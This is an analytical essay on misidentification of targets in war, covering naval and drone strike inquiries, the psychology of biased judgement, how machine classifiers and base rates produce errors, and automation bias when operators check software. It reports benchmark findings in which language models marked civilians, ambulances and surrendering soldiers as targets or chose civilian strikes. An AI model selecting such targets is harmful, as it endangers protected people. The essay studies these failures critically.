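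From that signal the crew inferred that the aircraft was an F-14, and someone labelled it as one on the large display. In the last minute before firing, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting, at times shouting, that it was losing height and gaining speed. It lost no height until a missile hit it. Several of the crew later remembered it at about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but it was then at nearly 13,000. It came down through 7,800 feet only as it fell into the sea.

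Some people doubted that the aircraft was hostile. One officer noticed it climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, based on its course, its lack of radar emissions and past experience. Two of the frigate's crew remembered identifying it as a pilgrim flight and telling a superior, who did not remember hearing this.

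Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the console directly in front of the adviser's seat, where a glance would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The large display, which Rogers had set to follow the gunboats, could not show altitude. Rogers was also dealing with a jammed gun while the ship turned so sharply that books fell off the desks.

Either of two explanations for the false reports could be right. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed them to "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack. This resembles what Bruner and Postman's students did with the trick cards, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the falling range and others had mistaken it for altitude.

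Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, and the defence secretary withdrew the censure. Crowe reasoned that an attacker could hide in an airway and send a civil code, and Rogers had reasoned that an F-14 could fly with its radar switched off. Both points are true, but together they mean that almost nothing an airliner normally does could have shown that it was civilian, apart from answering the radio or turning away. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the neighbouring air-traffic control area in one week that July. Yet the crew had started with the aircraft designated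 "unidentified assumed hostile", the opposite of the legal presumption in favour of civilians.

Crowe's first public account repeated some of the crew's errors. He described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the right height, speed and code, but it could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe's endorsement of the inquiry explains. The crew made the identification and ignored accurate data in doing so. A different error persists in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), which states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

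### Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and Afghan troops were near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when three vehicles appeared some miles away. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for hours. Helicopters then destroyed them, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), which summarises an inquiry by Major General Timothy McHale.

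The drone's crew sat at a base in Nevada. The Los Angeles Times explained in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) that analysts elsewhere watched the same video, and that an air controller with the ground force linked the crew to the force's commander. The analysts, known as screeners, were in Florida and typed their observations into a chat window. The crew read these and decided what to tell the controller by radio.

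*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations blog essay that reconstructs the night from McHale's files, shows how the evidence changed as the crew passed it on. The infra-red picture showed vehicles, people getting in and out, and shapes that might have been rifles. When the screeners reported a possible weapon, the pilot relayed it at once. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child, and soon afterwards two children. The crew objected, suggested that one might be a teenager, and complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the controller there were two "possible children". After seeing what looked like a scuffle in one of the vehicles, the pilot also reported the potential use of human shields, without asking the screeners.

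The crew treated innocent signs as incriminating. They took cold patches on the passengers' chests for weapons wrapped in clothing, so they treated not seeing a rifle as evidence that one was hidden. When the passengers stopped to say the dawn prayer, as most observant Muslims do, the camera operator said that this was what the Taliban did.

McHale found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. This fits confirmation bias, but the crew also openly wanted a strike, and it is impossible to cleanly separate their mistaken belief from that wish. The ground commander waited patiently for hours but still did not properly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

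The headquarters meant to analyse the situation should have provided a second check. Its night officer had been in the post for three weeks, its senior officers were asleep, and the officer on duty saw no reason to wake them. Requests for help also changed as they were passed along. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews understood that troops were already fighting.

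The screeners had seen the children and reported them. The failure was that their doubts had to pass through a crew that had already made up its mind. McHale's inquiry led to reprimands for four officers and admonishments for two more.

### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a family courtyard. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie described the drone strike at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

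McKenzie's staff had received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent attacks in 36 hours, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that the staff linked to the armed group ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours and filmed the driver dropping off and picking up passengers, and men moving bags and jugs. The team inferred that the load was explosives and that a man who approached the car at the end was an accomplice. They fired at 4:53 p.m., when the car was parked about three kilometres from the airport.

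White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, and one of the car's stops was an American aid organisation's office. *The New York Times* later concluded that the jugs contained water. Everything the team saw was consistent with people carrying supplies around a city, but also with a bomb plot. In signal detection theory, such evidence is weak because it barely raises sensitivity, and eight hours of it would still not have distinguished a bomber from an aid worker. After the airport bombing, the fear of missing another attacker probably lowered the criterion as well.

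The published findings identify no member of the strike team who objected, but McKenzie said some of the intelligence conflicted with what the drones observed. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, seconds before the missile hit. The team believed the courtyard was clear. Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that reviewers of the video found partly hidden figures moving there, and that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found evidence of children two minutes before the launch.

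The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's findings, attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. It reports no breach of the law of armed conflict. Said recommended changes to the two precautions that failed, which were testing the belief about the car against an innocent explanation and checking who was in the courtyard.

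Said's full report is classified, so its finding on the law is hard to assess. The military released only part of another inquiry, giving *The New York Times* 66 redacted pages after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that Said treated the strike as unique when the method of inferring guilt from movements was in question. The objection has force because avoiding confirmation bias helps only if the available evidence can distinguish the innocent from the guilty.

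### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, explains errors of this kind with a theory from psychology. The theory divides human reasoning into fast automatic processes, such as those used to ride a bicycle, and slow deliberative ones, such as those used to make a diplomatic decision. Deliberation needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and Sharkey lists four weaknesses that make it dangerous in choosing targets.

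When people reason automatically, they settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and suppress doubt. They invent causes and intentions, so an observer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. They tend to believe what is suggested to them and to confirm what they already believe, which Sharkey connects with automation bias when the suggestion comes from a computer. They also rely on the evidence at hand without considering what is missing. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, when a look around would show a wolf among the man's goats. Sharkey bases a scale of human control over weapons on this account.

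Psychologists disagree about the division between fast and slow thinking more than Sharkey suggests in presenting it as well established, with a century of research behind it. David Melnikoff and John Bargh, in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), object that the supposed marks of automatic thinking, such as being fast, unconscious and unintended, often do not occur together. For example, a skilled driver changes gear intentionally but with hardly any attention. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), defend a narrower distinction, based on whether a process needs working memory. But they call it a fallacy to blame fast thinking for all errors and credit slow thinking with all correct answers.

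The four weaknesses Sharkey lists hold up fairly well against this criticism, since people do jump to conclusions and overlook missing evidence whether or not the mind has two systems. The hope that deliberation will correct them is weaker. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students were not in a hurry, and McKenzie insisted that Kabul "was not a rushed strike". The team spent eight hours cross-checking the car against intelligence, yet McKenzie also said there had been no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true, because the team used its hours mostly to collect more of the same kind of evidence.

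Fast judgements can also be good ones. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, whose work Sharkey relies on, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, examined when to trust them. They agreed that the situation must contain regular clues and that the person must have had the chance to learn them from feedback. A drone crew gets plenty of practice in following a car, but much less feedback on whether the people it took for fighters were in fact fighters.

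### What people do well

Drone crews sometimes stop strikes because something feels wrong. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, discusses such cases in a chapter of McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen's *Remote Warfare* (2021). Joseph Campo, an Air Force colonel, interviewed more than a hundred crew members, and 22 of them described stopping or delaying a strike that others had directed. They looked again, assessed the scene for themselves and proposed an alternative. All 22 believed that civilians would almost certainly have been hurt if they had not intervened.

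Chapa interviewed 31 more crew members and support staff. One pilot described a ground controller who, disoriented and under fire, ordered a strike and gave their own position as the target. The camera operator thought the target looked wrong, and the crew checked before firing. The pilot thought a machine would have attacked the coordinates it was given.

Another pilot told Chapa about flying an unarmed surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan. Analysts and ground staff watching its video reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert (a drain under a road), and others began preparing a strike. The crew were not convinced and held up the process several times. Eventually the two figures walked up to a pair of adults, and the difference in size showed that the two were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert so the water could flow.

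The crew used several abilities that are easy to overlook. They could imagine an ordinary reason for being at a drain, which requires knowing how people live as well as what bombers look like. They kept watching after others thought they had seen enough. Without being asked, they also made the comparison with the adults, which raised their sensitivity in the technical sense by adding information that the earlier picture lacked.

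These are crews' accounts of their own good judgement, given to interviewers from their own service. Nobody has counted how often crews hesitated when the bomb was real, or felt that nothing was wrong and killed a child. Chapa acknowledges that the interviews cannot support conclusions about frequency. The interviews do show that people can catch such errors, as the doubters on the Vincennes and the Sides and the screeners in Florida also did.

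The culvert case nearly reversed the roles in Uruzgan. At the culvert, the analysts saw bombers and the crew suspected a mistake, while in Uruzgan the analysts saw children and the crew saw fighters. Neither job made people reliably better observers. But the culvert crew controlled the camera and could delay the strike while they kept looking, whereas the Uruzgan analysts, who were in Florida, could only type messages.

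## How machines classify targets and where they go wrong

A classifier is a program that takes in data about a person or object and calculates which category to assign it to, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. The Harpy does something like this with its stored library of radar signals, but engineers now usually train a classifier on many examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

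### Scores and thresholds

A toy classifier might start every vehicle at −2 points, then add 3 for a row of tubes, add 1 for a covered load and subtract 1 for being on a farm track. The lorry has all three features, so its total is 1. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which for the lorry is 0.73. The program labels a vehicle a launcher if its score exceeds a threshold, so it would label the lorry a launcher at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

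Modern image classifiers start from pixels and use millions or billions of learned numbers, so nobody can see the reasons for a score as easily as here. The threshold works the same way, though. It is the decision criterion of signal detection theory, so moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and training cannot determine where to set it.

In Project Maven, computer-vision models label potential targets in live video, and people can validate the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Other classifiers score people using records of their phones, contacts and movements, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did for most residents of Gaza.

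### Where mistakes enter

Wolf divides the use of such a system into five stages and argues that the duty of verification applies at all of them, because a mistake at any stage can get a civilian killed. In the first, legal qualification, people decide which classes of person or object are lawful targets. If they wrongly include the tax clerks of an armed group's civil administration, even a flawless classifier will identify those clerks as targets. The precaution at this stage is a legal review of the definition before anyone applies it. Wolf sees little sign so far that states want AI to do the legal qualification.

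Next the force chooses a method for identifying targets, such as soldiers at a checkpoint, analysts with files, or software whose proposals an operator confirms. The chosen method may wrongly select more civilians than an available alternative. Testing the methods on the same cases and counting their mistakes would reveal this. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the software should do worse.

The third stage is the choice of features. Some features are themselves the legal reason for attacking, and Wolf calls these legally determinative. For example, if carrying ammunition for an armed group makes a person a target, software that detects the carrying uses a legally determinative feature. Other features are proxies, which usually accompany the legal reason. Wearing a uniform does not make someone a lawful target, but people in uniform usually belong to the enemy forces, and that membership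 does make them lawful targets. Civilians can share a proxy, so the force has to find out how many of them do before relying on it.

During classification, the software applies the features to a particular case, and it may malfunction or mistake a shadow for a tube. Repairing the software, giving it more computing time and capturing the object in more pixels all reduce such errors. The operator who confirms or rejects the result can also use a feature the software did not, for instance by asking the patrol whether the farms near the orchard irrigate their fields.

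Identification and location come last. A soldier who meets someone in the field usually needs to know either whether the person belongs to the enemy group or whether they are a particular wanted person. Software that picks names out of records and then searches for those people has to get both right. If it finds people through their phones, someone else, such as a brother, may be carrying the phone. Requiring a second sign of identity lowers that risk but means missing some real targets.

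Errors from different stages also accumulate. Suppose nine in ten names on a list belong to fighters, and the software locates nine in ten people correctly, whether or not they are fighters. Then only 81 strikes in 100 will hit a fighter from the list, even if every bomb lands where the pilot aimed it.

### Base rates and the cost of a stricter threshold

Suppose a force screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are fighters. Its system correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fighters and 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians. Of the 27,800 people flagged, about 35 per cent are civilians.

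The list includes so many civilians because fighters are rare. If only 0.2 per cent of the population were fighters, 85 per cent of the people on the same system's list would be civilians. The system would look much more accurate if the force tested it on a sample in which half the people were fighters, because only about 1 per cent of those flagged would be civilians.

"Rate of false positives" can mean the 1 per cent of civilians whom the system flags or the 35 per cent of flagged people who are civilians. Wolf uses it in both senses. A commander about to act on the list of flagged people needs the second figure, and cannot calculate it from the first without knowing the base rate. Wolf thinks an extremely high rate could make the attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if the operators do not correct it, but does not specify how high the rate would have to be.

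A stricter threshold shortens the list. The table below assumes, as in the earlier example of the analyst, that fighters' and civilians' scores form two bell curves of equal width.

| Share of civilians flagged | Share of fighters caught | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 500 | 49,000 | 72% |
| 1% | 90% | 2,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
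| 0.1% | 70% | 6,050 | 980 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 10,900 | 98 | 1% |

Tightening the threshold from the second row to the third takes 8,820 civilians off the list, along with about 4,050 fighters. Whether a commander has to accept losing those fighters as targets depends on how the dispute about feasibility is resolved. Under Wolf's rule, it depends on what the fighters would do, while the stricter reading makes it hard to justify staying at the second row.

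Real scores seldom follow bell curves so far from the middle, so a force would have to measure these figures by testing the system on people whose status the force already knows. In practice, it would take their status from its own intelligence files. If a file wrongly lists someone as a fighter and the system makes the same error, the test counts the result as correct.

### Features that only correlate with being a fighter

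When fighters wear no uniform, a system has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, someone with all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter. With nine features, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70. Other features lower the probability. For example, being a woman might cut it to 0.1 per cent if the group has no known female members.

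Journalists reported that the features used to classify people in Gaza included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, though Israel disputes their account. None of these features makes anyone a lawful target. A militant's cousin, doctor or grocer may be in the same group. People who flee bombing also change address often, so this feature may stop distinguishing fighters from civilians during the war in which the force relies on it.

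Software can also learn misleading signs from its training data. In another of Wolf's examples, most of the fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat the first group's dress and appearance as signs of a fighter. It will then flag too many civilians as fighters in places where civilians also belong to that group. Counting errors separately for each group and district would expose this problem, which a low average error rate could hide.

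### Measured accuracy and changed conditions

Machines identify military equipment very well in clean test images. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez (2026) trained a model to pick out fine details of targets in radar images with 98 per cent accuracy. A human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell vehicle types apart in such images. But the images came from a public collection that American researchers made in the 1990s, and Sizhe Chen and colleagues had already reached 99 per cent accuracy on ten of its vehicle types in 2016.

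Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in an American corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven system, whose accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for the current system.

CSIS describes Maven as a way to speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made American targeting more accurate. Outsiders cannot determine whether it has without an error rate from the field. Even the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is classified.

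A classifier learns from the pictures its makers had, so it can fail in snow if those pictures showed none. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A new type of vehicle can also appear that fits none of the classifier's categories, or a familiar feature can change its meaning, as changes of address do when a population flees.

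*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested how poor visibility affects models that match pictures to written descriptions. The best model correctly named 88.5 per cent of clear photographs showing 18 types of military vehicle. The researchers then covered more and more of each picture with grey shapes. For a model that scored 81 per cent on clear pictures, covering about 80 per cent of the image with solid bars lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, while the same amount of simulated rain lowered it by 60. Solid bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, while rain breaks up every part of the picture.

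When the researchers retrained only the final layer of one model on military photographs, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 56 to 88 per cent. Its average accuracy across all levels of simulated snow, calculated from the published scores, rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. A force that tested both versions only in good weather would therefore overestimate how much retraining had improved the model's accuracy in snow.

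Every photograph in that test showed a military vehicle, so the classifier only had to decide which kind. It could have scored 100 per cent and still mislabelled every farm lorry as a military truck. A test of whether a classifier can help verify targets needs to include many civilian objects that look like targets.

A force cannot pick the most robust system from tests in familiar surroundings. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detectors on scenes like those in their training data and then on unfamiliar ones, and the detectors' ranking changed. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

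Engineers can look for such weaknesses in advance. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to group a classifier's mistakes by what the images had in common, which people now do slowly by hand. In tests on non-military images, the method found flaws that the researchers had planted. It also sorted military images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of the groups overlapped, which makes it harder for engineers to know what to fix.

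### Deception and bad records

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), language models wrote software to keep a simulated drone's camera on a vehicle that someone had already marked. The best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of flights, but a moving, drab one on only 8 per cent. No model dealt consistently with camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. The simulated camera was poor, and some real weapons have dedicated tracking equipment, so these rates do not apply to weapons in service.

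Decoys have long fooled human pilots, and a bomb that hits an inflatable tank may harm nobody. Other tricks fool only machines. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle, although no person would have mistaken it for one. An enemy could use the same technique to make a military vehicle look harmless to software, or a civilian one look like a target.

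False data can also mislead a system about its location, and false data that stays plausible is harder to detect than a sudden loss of signal. Anthropic had the models write navigation software for a drone whose GPS signal might be false. The better models' software handled a lost signal fairly well, but every model's software did badly when the signal drifted slowly away from the true position.

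Wrong records can cause a machine to misclassify a target even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. The databases that listed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address would have misled a computer just as they misled the reviewers. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. That many sources can expose an error in one of them, but only if they are independent, because databases that copied the same outdated entry will all agree. The precaution is to record where each entry came from and when someone last checked it.

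### Scores that overstate certainty

A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the objects with that score really are launchers. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple correction using fresh test data removed much of the error. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but which a classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. A high score may therefore mean only that the image resembles one known category more than the others.

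Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on vehicles of which half are launchers, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the vehicle is a launcher. If the force then uses it where one vehicle in fifty is a launcher, the odds before classification are 1 to 49. A score of 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine, giving 9 to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent. The screen still shows 0.9 unless someone has adjusted for the lower base rate.

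Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, and that these tests show little about how the models would behave in a military hierarchy under time pressure.

### Recognising an object and judging its status

Correctly identifying an object as a tank usually settles most of the question of whether it may be attacked, since a tank is a military objective by its nature. Identifying someone as a soldier settles much less, because a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is legally protected but wears the same uniform as one who is attacking. For a civilian, the question is whether the person is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, the criteria are whether an act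 is likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to support one side against the other. A camera can show someone carrying a box to a truck, but it can't show whether the purpose is to support one side.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack on the night in 2019 when American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third lost an arm, although the US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

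General-purpose language models can now interpret images as well as text. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that such models have tended to make fewer errors in recognising objects, although a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. Judging whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked remains a problem. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), testers asked leading models to mark targets in pictures from simulated drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In real satellite images, many also marked the school in Minab, Iran, that an American strike had hit in February 2026.

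Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, and most of its drone pictures were computer-generated, so its results cannot be used as an error rate for a weapon. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model that can recognise an ambulance will leave it off a list of targets.

Knowing the rules does not seem to be the main obstacle. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, American rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, and the strongest models did well on questions about positive identification. But each question stated the facts and offered three answers, one of which was correct, whereas the hard part in the orchard strike was finding out the facts.

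Models do less well when they have to choose an action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and all three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA chose an average of 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. These models are now old, and they were playing governments, which is quite a different task from checking a target.

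*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with features such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The leading commercial models mostly kept to the law, but some models small enough to run on field equipment broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to run on weaker hardware. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations. A force should therefore test the version it will install, with the gaps in information it expects, because a larger model's good results are weak evidence of how a smaller or compressed version will perform.

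### What machines do better

The most obvious advantage of machine classification is speed. Anthropic had models sort people in invented social-media data into those of interest to an investigation, their close associates, and bystanders. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered a full assessment in about 11 minutes. The data were not fully realistic, and being of interest to an investigator is very different from being a lawful target. Still, the same speed could help a force search for evidence that a suspected fighter is a civilian.

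Machines can also draw on more knowledge than any one analyst. In another of Anthropic's tests, the same model guessed where photographs were taken with a median error of 37 kilometres. Champion players of a similar guessing game had a median error of 151 kilometres on different pictures. An error of 37 kilometres is too large for aiming a weapon, although the model placed almost a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre.

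Software does not tire, panic or want revenge. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found, in searches modelled on baggage screening, that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. A classifier with a fixed threshold applies the same threshold to the thousandth empty picture as to the first. It also gives the same picture the same score every time, though many language models vary their answers. Consistency makes errors easier to find and correct, but every unit that uses the software will repeat them until someone corrects them.

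A force can test a classifier on thousands of labelled cases before using it and count the mistakes, which would be impractical with a tired analyst. However, the measured error rate will not hold for every place and season.

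## What happens when a person checks a machine's recommendation

A force that knows its software makes mistakes can argue that an operator looks at every recommendation before anyone attacks. How much protection this gives depends on how often the operator really checks and how many mistakes those checks find.

### How many errors survive

Suppose the software has recommended a wrong target. With probability r, the operator approves the recommendation without checking it. Otherwise the operator does check, but misses the error with probability m. The share of the machine's errors that survive is then

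r + (1 − r)m

An operator who checks every recommendation might miss 10 per cent of the machine's errors. If the same operator accepted half the recommendations without checking them, 55 per cent of the errors would get through (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Training the operator to spot errors better could reduce that only to 50 per cent, because the errors in the unchecked half would still get through.

In the earlier example of a force that screens a million people, the software flagged 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so civilians made up 35 per cent of the list. Assume that a real check removes nine in ten of the civilians and mistakenly removes one in ten of the fighters. If operators check every name, 980 civilians remain, about 6 per cent of the reduced list. If they check half the names and approve the rest unchecked, 5,390 civilians remain, or 24 per cent. In both cases the operators approve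 or reject every name, so nobody could tell from a log of their decisions whether they had checked.

Adding a second operator who works the same way would cut the surviving share from 55 to 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55), but only if the two operators' failures are independent, which they may well not be. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to over-rely on automation as people working alone. The reviewers who approved the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also failed together, because their databases contained the same outdated address.

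The formula simplifies by treating r as the same for every error. An operator may look harder at a recommendation that seems odd, and so catch the crude errors but miss the plausible ones. A force could also easily underestimate m. The pictures that fool software, such as a vehicle half hidden by snow, are often hard for people too, so a checker who does well on ordinary pictures may do much worse on the ones the software got wrong.

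### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists who studied pilots coined the term automation bias for relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a definition from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which the machine's output becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving an attack on a farm lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning, for instance by overlooking a roadside clinic that the software failed to mark.

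Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that they should follow it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In targeting, aversion can lead to civilian deaths as well as missed military opportunities. The drone crew in Uruzgan argued with human screeners who reported children, and a crew could just as easily dismiss a correct warning from software.

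A person can misjudge a machine in more than one way at once. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and also treated them as independent of their own judgement. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. Treating related judgements as independent makes people too confident when the judgements agree. Suppose an analyst and the software each put the odds that a vehicle is a launcher at three to one. If both started from even odds and had independent evidence, the combined odds would be nine to one, a probability of 90 per cent. If both judged the same blurred video in the same way, the odds may still be only three to one, or 75 per cent.

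### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to check

An operator who has checked two hundred recommendations and found nothing wrong has some reason to skip the next check. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, cite a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected few of the failures of a highly reliable automated system. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Constancy may therefore matter as well as accuracy, since operators who sometimes see the system perform badly remember to keep checking.

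Someone who does check may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as people did with rare tools in the searches modelled on baggage screening. Jeremy Wolfe, who ran those experiments, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers in breast cancer screening miss more as the disease gets rarer. If looking for a machine's mistakes resembles looking for tools or tumours, m rises as the machine improves and its mistakes become rarer.

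Better software can let more errors through if operators check it less, but a large enough improvement reduces the total even if they stop checking. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of its recommendations, and operators accept 20 per cent of recommendations without checking and miss one error in ten when they check. Then 28 per cent of the errors survive, which is 28 in every thousand recommendations. A new version halves the error rate to 5 per cent, and the impressed operators start accepting 80 per cent of recommendations without checking. Now 82 per cent of the errors survive, or 41 in every thousand recommendations. If the new version were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, operators who never checked would let through ten errors in every thousand recommendations.

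An operator can also check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one without being biased. The bias is checking less than the machine's record and the stakes justify. An operator who never learns which recommendations were wrong has no good way to know that record.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults use a machine's advice, with 1,000 people from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures, learning after each whether they had been right, and then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds for each.

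After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

The participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of what they knew about it, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

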